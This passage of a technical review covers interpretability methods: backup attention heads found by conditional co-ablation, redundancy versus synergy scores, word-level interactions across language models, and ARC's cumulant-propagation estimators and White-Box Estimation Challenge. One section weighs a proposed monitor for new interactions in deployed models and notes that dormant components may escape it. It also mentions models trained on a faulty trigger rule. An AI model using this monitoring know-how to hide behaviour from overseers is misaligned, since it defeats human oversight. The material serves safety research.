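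The type of ablation also affects the comparison. As MacLeod and colleagues note, Wang and colleagues resampled the name-movers but knocked out the backups. The 0.72 above comes from setting both groups to zero, so it measures the same kind of interaction but is not an estimate of K_f. The finding that backups exist is more robust than any particular number. When Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with mean, resampled and random replacements, the search worked slightly better than it had with zeros.

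### How can we find backups that do nothing?

A perfect backup has no effect on a normal run, so the usual scores miss it. Gong and colleagues show this by constructing a model whose output depends on q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the activity of a backup. When q and b are each 0 or 1, this expression is OR. When q is 1, removing the backup changes nothing and the derivative with respect to b is zero, so neither single ablations nor gradient-based scores can distinguish the backup from an irrelevant head with the same activity.

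Their method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, starts from a set of primary heads that the researcher supplies:

1. Remove each remaining head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove all the primary heads together.
3. Remove each remaining head again, this time from the model without the primary heads.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

The output here is the whole set of scores for possible next words, weighted toward probable words, so the method needs no correct answers. Gong and colleagues prove that when other heads are removed, the change in a head's effect on the scores is the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, from pairs up to the full set. They measure interactions as departures from the intact network, whereas the dividends in the section on Shapley-style scores start from a state with every input missing. For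 two components, the two versions have the same size and opposite signs.

They tested how well different scores separate the eight documented backups from the other non-primary heads. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the ranking | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|
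| Effect with the primary heads present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the primary heads removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect, pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| Growth in effect, all interactions | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Higher-order interactions add little, since pairs alone reach 0.927. But measuring the pairs separately takes 567 evaluations of the prompt set, while the full method takes 283 because it removes all the primary heads at once, which captures interactions of every order.

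The method is a little less precise than these figures suggest. Four of its eight highest-ranked heads are documented backups, as are six of the top twenty. The documented set may itself be incomplete, since other heads clearly take part in the compensation. The results also depend on which heads are removed first. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead gave an average of only 0.40, so CoAx does not simply find heads that become important after any disturbance.

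Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers, so their labels may favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and copy what they attend to, but contribute little in a normal run. They found five, three of which were documented backups. On this set, CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

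The evidence from other behaviours and models is weaker. Across four kinds of primary head, the growth in a head's effect correlated positively with its measured contribution to repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researchers also tested eight other language models on repeated sequences of random words. In each model, they removed the main induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, together with ten heads chosen by CoAx. This always did more damage than removing the induction heads with ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.7 times as great, but the figure for one of the gradient-based methods was 6.9, so CoAx did not show the clear advantage it had at finding backups in GPT-2 small.

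### Is a joint effect above the sum redundancy or synergy?

Two components are redundant if either can do the job alone, and synergistic if the job needs both. Researchers often describe redundancy as a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which is correct if "effect" means the gain from adding components. If it means the damage from removing them, the joint effect of redundant components is larger than the sum, as it is for the backup heads.

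Let v(S) be the output when only the components in S are present. The joint damage minus the two single damages is

[v(x,y) − v(∅)] − [v(x,y) − v(y)] − [v(x,y) − v(x)] = −[v(x,y) − v(x) − v(y) + v(∅)].

The last bracket is the pair's dividend. If we instead add components to an empty system, the joint gain minus the two single gains is [v(x,y) − v(∅)] − [v(x) − v(∅)] − [v(y) − v(∅)], which equals the dividend. The measured interaction between the same pair therefore has opposite signs in the two experiments.

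| Wiring | Damage: each alone | Damage: both | Gain: each alone | Gain: both | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either component is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: both components are needed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

OR describes two parallel routes to the output. Removing one does nothing while the other remains, so removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Adding the second when the first is already present gains nothing, so adding both gains less than the sum of the separate additions. AND describes two steps on one route. Removing either breaks the route, so removing the other as well does no further damage. The two components are still not redundant, because neither can replace the other.

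The primary and backup heads fit the OR pattern only partly. The dividend of the two groups is 2.57 − 2.27 − 2.29 + 1.27 = −0.72. The margin is still 1.27 with all eleven heads removed, so other parts of the network can still favour the correct name. Real components may also be connected partly in parallel and partly in series, and the dividend gives only the net result.

A joint ablation alone does not reveal the sign of an interaction. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) altered growing groups of neurons in medical language models. For each neuron, they replaced the size of every output weight with the average size and kept the weight's sign. In AlphaMed-8B, altering the highest-ranked neuron reduced the margin for the correct answer by 0.763. Altering the top 8 reduced it by 1.678, and the top 32 by 3.198. The reduction grew more slowly than the number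 of neurons, which fits the AND pattern but would also happen if the effects simply added up, because the researchers altered the most influential neurons first. To measure the interaction, we would need the sum of the 32 separate effects on the same questions.

Tests that keep a small set of components have a similar limitation. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studied a network that identifies the particles behind sprays of debris in a collider. Keeping six of its sixteen heads preserved 97.3% of its performance on a standard measure of classification, but about one in 25 random sets of six did at least as well. Since there are 8,008 possible sets, this suggests that roughly 320 would pass the same test. We can't tell from the test whether this is because different heads can stand in for one another or because many heads hardly matter.

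### Can one signed number describe a pair?

The sign convention does not help when a pair is redundant in some circumstances and synergistic in others. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed score per pair cannot represent both. Positive and negative contrasts can average to zero, as they did for the majority function.

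Their method therefore keeps the extremes. For a pair of heads, it calculates the contrast for every set of other heads. The largest positive contrast is the pair's synergy, and the size of the most negative contrast is its redundancy. For a single head, it calculates the gain from adding the head to every set of others. The smallest gain is the head's unique contribution. Its redundancy is the gain when it is added alone minus the smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone. If two heads form an OR, each has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy, while if they form an AND, each has a synergy of 1 and no redundancy.

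Aghilar and colleagues also prove a result about the parity of three random bits, where changing any one bit changes the output. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of 1/4 or −1/4, although no two bits have any effect without the third. Other indices, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, give the pairs zero. Aghilar and colleagues regard both outcomes as failures. But the zeros arise only if the index also scores all three bits together, and that score contains the whole effect, +1/2 or −1/2. If we report only pairs, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a third of the effect. The theorem is a good argument against relying on pair scores alone, but not against signed numbers in general, because the full set of dividends determines v(S) for every S, and therefore the new synergy and redundancy values. Aghilar and colleagues say that their proof covers this function and is not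 a universal impossibility result.

They applied the method to ten GPT-2 heads involved in the indirect-object task. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, so they could evaluate all of them, replacing the output of each head left out of a subset with its average. Three of the ten are the primary name-movers, and four are S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. The other three are a duplicate-token head, an induction head and a previous-token head, which work at earlier stages.

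| Pairs of heads | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name-movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |

Several rows match the connections we would expect between heads. The induction head passes information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads, so they act in sequence, and their pairs have high synergy. The duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition in two different ways, and their pair is purely redundant. The paper's caption describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but its figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name-movers and S-inhibition heads.

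The name-movers are the most relevant case for the paper's argument because their average synergy and redundancy are both substantial. But these averages cover three pairs, so one pair could account for most of the synergy and another for most of the redundancy. Taking the largest value over 256 sets of other heads also tends to raise both numbers, because it favours sets with large random error. The experiment does not measure the interaction between primary and backup heads, since none of the ten heads is a documented backup.

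The single-head results are stronger evidence that heads should be tested in different contexts. Adding name-mover 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) to a network without the other nine heads lowers the margin by 0.24, but adding it in its most favourable context raises the margin by 0.78. A name-mover is of little use without information about which name to copy. The S-inhibition heads raise the margin by 0.22 to 0.47 even when added alone, probably because the backup name-movers, which the researchers left in place, can use their information.

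### Interactions between words

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured interactions between the words of a prompt to test whether different language models respond to the same combinations. They used 16 open models, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, with 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each prompt, they chose ten meaningful words and ran the models on all 1,024 ways of masking them. The output was the log-odds of one particular next word.

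They describe each output as a sum of AND interactions, which contribute when all the words in a set are visible, and OR interactions, which contribute when at least one is. For example, an AND interaction between "strong" and "spatial" added 0.87 to one model's score for "variation", and an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowered the score for "rules" by 0.53.

Using both types of interaction makes the description much shorter. If an output is the OR of ten words, all 1,023 non-empty sets of words have non-zero dividends, with signs that alternate by set size, but a single OR interaction expresses the same function. As in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the method chooses the mix of types that minimizes the total size of the interactions. Typically, 50 to 150 of the 2,046 possible interactions were enough to describe a prompt.

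Lou and colleagues count an interaction as shared if two models both have it with the same sign. On average, pairs of models shared between 2 and 22 interactions per prompt, while 58 to 78 belonged to only one model. The shared interactions were stronger and tended to involve fewer words. Those found in only one model often had opposite signs and cancelled each other out.

If two models each had 80 interactions chosen at random from the 2,046, they would share about three, and one or two of those would also have the same sign. The lower end of the reported range is therefore close to chance, and the upper end is far above it. This comparison is rough because real interactions are not spread evenly over sets of all sizes. The count also includes single-word sets, so some of the agreement is about which words matter and not about how they combine.

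Among the more advanced models, shared interactions account for 61% to 77% of the prediction score. This percentage compares the net total of the shared interactions with the net total of the rest, so a model's own interactions barely reduce it if they are large but cancel. Lou and colleagues also chose a next word that both models ranked highly, which makes agreement more likely. They interpret the unshared interactions as something like noise, but cancellation on one prompt does not establish this. Two opposing interactions can stop cancelling when a word changes, and the difference between the models would then affect their predictions.

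### Could a new interaction serve as a warning?

MacLeod and colleagues proposed monitoring a deployed model for interactions that were absent from thoroughly supervised data. The experiments above do not test this proposal, because they measure interactions on fixed sets of prompts and do not test whether a new interaction predicts bad behaviour. But they suggest what such a monitor would have to handle.

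A component's importance can change sharply between ordinary datasets. Shreyas and colleagues identified 64 influential neurons in AlphaMed-8B using questions from one medical benchmark. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages lowered accuracy on that benchmark by 28.4 percentage points, but changed it by 0.0 and +0.8 points on two others. MacLeod and colleagues wanted to distinguish harmless shifts like this from dangerous ones, and the result supports their view that changes in single-component scores are, by themselves, a poor sign of danger.

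New interactions may be just as common, though. Lou and colleagues found that the mixture of interactions varied from prompt to prompt, and that most of those they extracted were weak. A monitor that raised an alarm for every unfamiliar combination of words would go off almost constantly. It would need to ignore interactions below a certain size, and it would probably work better on internal components, which are the same for every prompt.

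Self-repair could cause false alarms there too. The backup heads respond gradually as the primary heads weaken, so an unusual but harmless prompt that weakened the primary heads could make the backups important for the first time. A monitor might then detect a new interaction even though the model was still behaving correctly. But a dormant component may show no interaction until something activates it, so finding none on supervised data is only limited reassurance.

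The amount of computation is another obstacle. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and current models are far larger. Conditional co-ablation avoids checking every pair, but only because the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. A monitor for unexpected behaviour would not have that information.

Johnston and colleagues trained language models to follow a faulty rule for certain names. Because the faulty cases are known, a researcher could calculate the generalised Wick interactions between heads on normal and faulty prompts and test whether these interactions separate the two kinds of prompt better than single-head scores do.

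## Can cumulants give the expected output without running the model?

The sampling methods in the previous sections all run the model many times. For some networks, we can instead calculate the average output from the weights, using a method called cumulant propagation. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates the cumulants of the activations one layer at a time, and returns the mean at the last layer.

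Cumulant propagation uses cumulants differently from MacLeod and colleagues' decomposition. It calculates the joint expectation, whereas their K_f terms split an expected output according to which inputs come from the same example, regardless of how the expectations are obtained. For example, when a network's inputs are independent, every generalised cumulant term except the product expectation is zero, so the decomposition has only one nonzero term. The activations inside the network still depend on one another because they share inputs, and cumulant propagation has to track that dependence to calculate that term correctly.

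Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, in an appendix to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They applied it to arithmetic circuits, calculations built from additions and multiplications. All the later work described here comes from, or responds to, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation that Christiano founded. In 2025 ARC set itself the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains. The first detailed results for neural networks came in May 2026, in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method beat sampling on one class of networks.

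### The algorithm

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function φ to each result. The number n is the width. With L hidden layers, the output for an input x is

W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾x) …).

In most of the experiments, φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training: each is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The algorithm receives one particular set of weights and estimates the average output of that network when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. It has four steps:

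1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. The means are 0, the variances are 1, and everything else is 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weight matrix.
3. Pass them through φ, ignoring cumulants above some order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, apply the last matrix, and return the means.

Step 2 is exact, because cumulants are linear in each of their variables. If zᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all j, then

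κ(zᵢ, zₖ) = the sum of WᵢⱼWₖₗ κ(xⱼ, xₗ) over all j and l.

A third cumulant needs three weights per term instead of two, and so on. The approximation is in step 3. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the algorithm as one of a wider family of deduction–projection estimators, which alternate between computing one stage exactly and simplifying the result to limit its growth.

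### One step through a ReLU

Suppose that two values entering a layer of ReLUs are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, and we want the covariance of the two outputs. We first write the ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which appeared earlier as the Wick powers of a standard normal variable:

ReLU(z) = 0.3989 + 0.5z + 0.1995(z² − 1) − 0.0166(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The coefficient c_k of the degree-k polynomial is 1/k! times the average of the product of ReLU(z) and that polynomial. The cubic coefficient is zero.

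If we apply one Hermite polynomial to the first variable and another to the second, the average of their product is zero when their degrees differ and k!ρᵏ when both have degree k, where ρ is the correlation between the variables. The covariance of the outputs is therefore the sum of k!·c_k²·ρᵏ over all k ≥ 1.

| Degree k | Calculation | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5² × 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
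| 2 | 2 × 0.1995² × 0.25 | 0.0199 | 0.1449 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1449 |
| 4 | 24 × 0.0166² × 0.0625 | 0.0004 | 0.1453 |

The exact covariance is 0.1453, so the first two terms already come within 0.3% of it.

The result is also the generalised covariance K_f of ReLU(x)·ReLU(y). As in the formula for binary inputs, the first term is the covariance of the inputs times a quantity that depends on the function, which here is the average mixed derivative, 0.25.

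We could in principle calculate K_f for a whole network in this way. When inputs are jointly normal, drawing two of them separately sets their covariance to zero. We could then estimate both expectations by propagating the cumulants once with that covariance and once without it, and the difference would be K_f. Wu and colleagues use only independent inputs, for which K_f is zero.

The calculation above assumes that the values entering the ReLUs are jointly normal. This is exactly true in the first hidden layer, which is why the algorithm makes no error at all on networks with only one. In later layers it is approximately true if the network is wide, since each value is then a weighted sum of many weakly dependent activations. The third and higher cumulants measure the departure from normality, and they enter through the same coefficients. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the average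 ReLU output is

0.3989 + 0 × (third cumulant) − 0.0166 × (fourth cumulant) + …

In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) measured a median fourth cumulant of 0.37 (after rescaling to variance 1) near the end of 32-layer networks. That would lower the average ReLU output from 0.399 to 0.393. A method that stops at K = 2 leaves out this correction, and the error passes to the next layer.

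Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for several outputs at once. Each term is a product of one Hermite coefficient per output and one input cumulant per block of a partition. The formula includes only partitions that link all the outputs, because a cumulant is zero when its variables split into independent groups.

### Activations paired with themselves

Even the second term in the table matters little in a wide random network, because most pairs of activations are weakly correlated. The typical correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, which makes the second term 2% of the first. For K = 2, Wu and colleagues therefore keep just the first term for pairs of different activations. This would give a poor approximation in the example, 0.125, because the correlation there is 0.5, which is unusual in these networks.

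The shortcut fails for the variance of a single activation, because variance is the activation's covariance with itself and the correlation is therefore 1 at any width. For a ReLU with standard normal input, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.5 − 0.3989² = 0.341. Only n of the n² entries in the covariance matrix are variances, but each one is large, and an error of 27% in all of them carries through the rest of the network.

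Wu and colleagues make two repairs. First, they handle repeated activations separately. Calculating a variance requires only the averages of φ(Z) and φ(Z)² for a single normal variable Z, which we can calculate exactly for a ReLU. For higher orders, the algorithm expands powers of φ as well as φ itself. Second, when K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number from the next order up. With K = 1, for example, it tracks the means and the sum of the variances, because a ReLU's average output depends on its input's variance.

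These details separate the 2026 algorithm from earlier attempts. When the researchers removed both repairs, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider, and sampling was better again. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the team found the repairs only after making sampling the standard to beat.

### How much computation does it save?

Running a network of width n once takes about n² operations per layer. The average of N runs has a mean squared error proportional to 1/N, so reducing that error to ε² takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm takes at most this long, up to a constant factor. They also prove that a second version, which they call factorised, takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

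At order K, the basic algorithm has a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Sampling with the same number of operations would run the network nᴷ⁻¹ times and have an error of about 1/nᴷ⁻¹, which is n times larger. However, K has to be a whole number, so getting an error slightly below 1/nᴷ requires moving up an order and doing n times as much work, which cancels this advantage. The basic algorithm is therefore only guaranteed to match sampling.

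The factorised version saves another factor of n when K is at least 3, without changing the estimate. A network of width 256 has 256³, or nearly 17 million, third cumulants per layer. These all arise from the same few operations, so the algorithm can store them as products of matrices with 256² entries each.

The theorems come with several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows. The constant factors can depend on it.
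- The weights are random, and the error is an average over them, so an unlucky network could do worse.
- φ is a polynomial. The ReLU is not, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs to it.
- For the faster version, the target ε² must be at most of order 1/n². It also can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

The guarantee therefore concerns very wide networks and establishes nothing definite for any particular width. To test practical sizes, the researchers used ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They got the reference answers by running each network about 17 billion times.

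| Hidden layers, width 256 | Factorised algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Spreading the sample inputs evenly (quasi-Monte Carlo) improved sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

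These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, sampling often ran faster, because the researchers had not optimised their code for the hardware. That seems fixable, but for now someone who only wants an average from a small network would have little reason to switch.

### Rare outputs

The advantage is greater for events that almost never happen. If an event has a probability well below 1/N, N random runs will probably contain no case of it, so sampling will estimate its probability as zero. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. Their third-order algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about two in a million. It beat all the other methods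 they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

ARC is interested in the problem mainly because of this case. A developer might want to know how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, when that rate should be far too low to measure by testing. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

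The estimates are also differentiable, so we can train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce an estimated average loss, without choosing example inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training moved the weights away from their random starting values.

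### Deep networks and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

Each layer adds approximation error to that of the layers before it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling avoids this buildup because its error relative to the output's variance depends only on the number of runs.

Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced a public contest that ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up to improve on the algorithm. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed budget of arithmetic, and estimates the average value of each unit in the final layer. They may use any method, including sampling. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum share of 10% in the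 two main phases, and lower scores are better.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

Sampling won in Phase 1. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) measured an error of 62.8 millionths for ARC's second-order algorithm, about 39 times the error of Henry's own sampling-based entry. The table compares these errors with other Phase 1 results.

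| Method | Mean squared error (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Second-order cumulant propagation | 62.8 |
| Pepper's propagation with learned corrections | 15.0 |
| Henry's propagation with fitted corrections | about 7.4 |
| Henry's sampling-based entry | 1.61 |
| Most accurate published entry, using fixed inputs | 0.155 |

The last figure comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of entrants' methods. The most successful published designs still ran the network, but on inputs chosen in advance to be spread very evenly in all directions, so that the errors from individual inputs largely cancelled. One early example, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling.

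The factor of 39 overstates the weakness of cumulant propagation, because the two methods used very different amounts of computation. Pepper's implementation of the second-order method used only about 0.8% of the budget and had an error of 59 millionths. Plain sampling has an error of about 0.65 millionths with the whole budget, so with 0.8% of it the error would be around 80 millionths. At equal computation, the two methods were roughly equally accurate. A table in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* also supports this. It gives the median error of an analytic method divided by that of matched sampling, so a value below 1 means the analytic method had the lower error.

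| Hidden layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The main difficulty in Phase 1 was that cumulant propagation had no good way to use the other 99% of the budget. A sampler can run the network more times, but the second-order method gives the same answer however much time it has. Pepper calculated that carrying the full set of third cumulants through 32 layers would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire budget.

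Henry also investigated how the errors build up. A single second-order step given the true means and covariances from the previous layer had an error of 1.16 millionths at layer 32. When each step instead used the output of the one before, the error was 52 times as large. Replacing the estimated means with the true ones at every layer reduced the error to 1.64 millionths. But replacing the covariances with the true ones raised it from 60 to 100 millionths, because the errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling the errors in the means.

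This explains why formulas that make each step more accurate can make the final answer worse. To fix this, Henry used 40 example networks to fit the corrections to the calculation as it runs, including its errors. The fitted version was about eight times as accurate as the original, but it also needed 4,096 runs of each network to measure some cumulants, so it no longer avoided sampling.

Another team, whose work Henry's survey describes, kept the third-order algorithm but replaced the fourth cumulants with an approximation built from at most four patterns per layer. At layer 32, this approximation had 48% less error than carrying the fourth cumulants in factorised form, while using about 1/200 of the computation. It was still about eight times less accurate than a method that uses evenly spread inputs.

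### A wider network

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that this was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The new ratio of layers to width, 1/64, matches that of the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had got good results, so by their conjecture cumulant propagation should have performed well again.

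In September 2026, the entrant 504aldo published a third-order method in *Everything we tried*, along with its code, most of a research log and 25 failed ideas. The method scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. On these networks, the second-order method had an error of 3.93 millionths. Adding third cumulants reduced the error to 0.045 millionths, and approximating the fourth cumulants, with a few refinements, reduced it to 0.021 millionths.

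Most of the work went into reducing the arithmetic, since the published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times as much as the rules allowed. Every ReLU layer creates new third cumulants, and the later weights carry them forward, so by the last layer there are up to 15 separate contributions. 504aldo found that the main part of each contribution concentrates in fewer directions as it passes through more layers. The program therefore keeps recent contributions in full and stores older ones in 384 dimensions, and later 224, instead of 1,024. Together with faster matrix multiplication, this reduced the arithmetic to a quarter of the limit. Discarding the older contributions instead made the error many times larger.

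The approximation for the fourth cumulants is less principled. 504aldo noticed that the part that mattered was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer, and fitted the constants on eight public networks. No one knows why this works. These constants may not work for networks of another shape, whereas the formulas of Wu and colleagues apply to any width and depth.

504aldo ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard at the time, and the leaders had not disclosed their methods. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, but the standings are provisional because AIcrowd bases the prizes on a separate run with networks that no entrant has seen. The comparison with sampling does not depend on who wins. It shows that the depth problem in Phase 1 came largely from depth relative to width, and that higher cumulants are worth the extra computation when that ratio is small.

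### What would it take to handle a trained network?

Nearly all of these results are for networks with random weights, and the method works for reasons specific to those networks. In a wide random network, most activations are almost uncorrelated, and the higher cumulants get smaller with each order. Training can change both properties. For example, a unit that responds only when several conditions hold at once depends on a high-order cumulant of a few activations, and a cut-off at K = 3 would discard that cumulant however large it was.

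There are some results for small trained networks. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues used a second-order method in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, with separate input cumulants for each digit. ARC also reports making progress on trained two-layer MLPs in 2025. These networks are all much simpler than a language model, which has other kinds of component besides MLP layers.

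ARC's researchers expect that an estimator for trained networks will need advice, meaning extra information about which unusual cumulants or other structure to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which a second process would follow the training and record structure as it appears in the network. The estimator would use this record to calculate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic failure, and the developer would train the network to lower that estimate. ARC compares handling random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice at every training step to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

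The plan is based on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network has an explanation, no longer than the list of its weights, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of sampling in the same time without relying on samples. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for a large family of questions about the network, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

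The argument for the principle is that a large gap between an average and its expected value has a reason. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of 10,000 runs when a simple calculation predicts 50%, then something about the circuit is responsible, and a good enough explanation could point to it. The argument doesn't provide a way to find that explanation. ARC has a stronger version of the conjecture, in which finding the explanation takes no longer than training the model did, and the plan depends on something like this version being true.

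ARC had also conjectured another stronger version of the principle. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, and the sum of 1/N over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the sum of its squared errors over all N (its "cumulative squared error") finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. This result doesn't affect the original principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling.

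Real data are a further obstacle because cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the inputs. These are trivial for independent normal variables, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of English sentences. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem. We could estimate the inputs' low-order cumulants from a dataset, but the estimates would have their own sampling errors, and the inputs would be far from normal even before the first layer.
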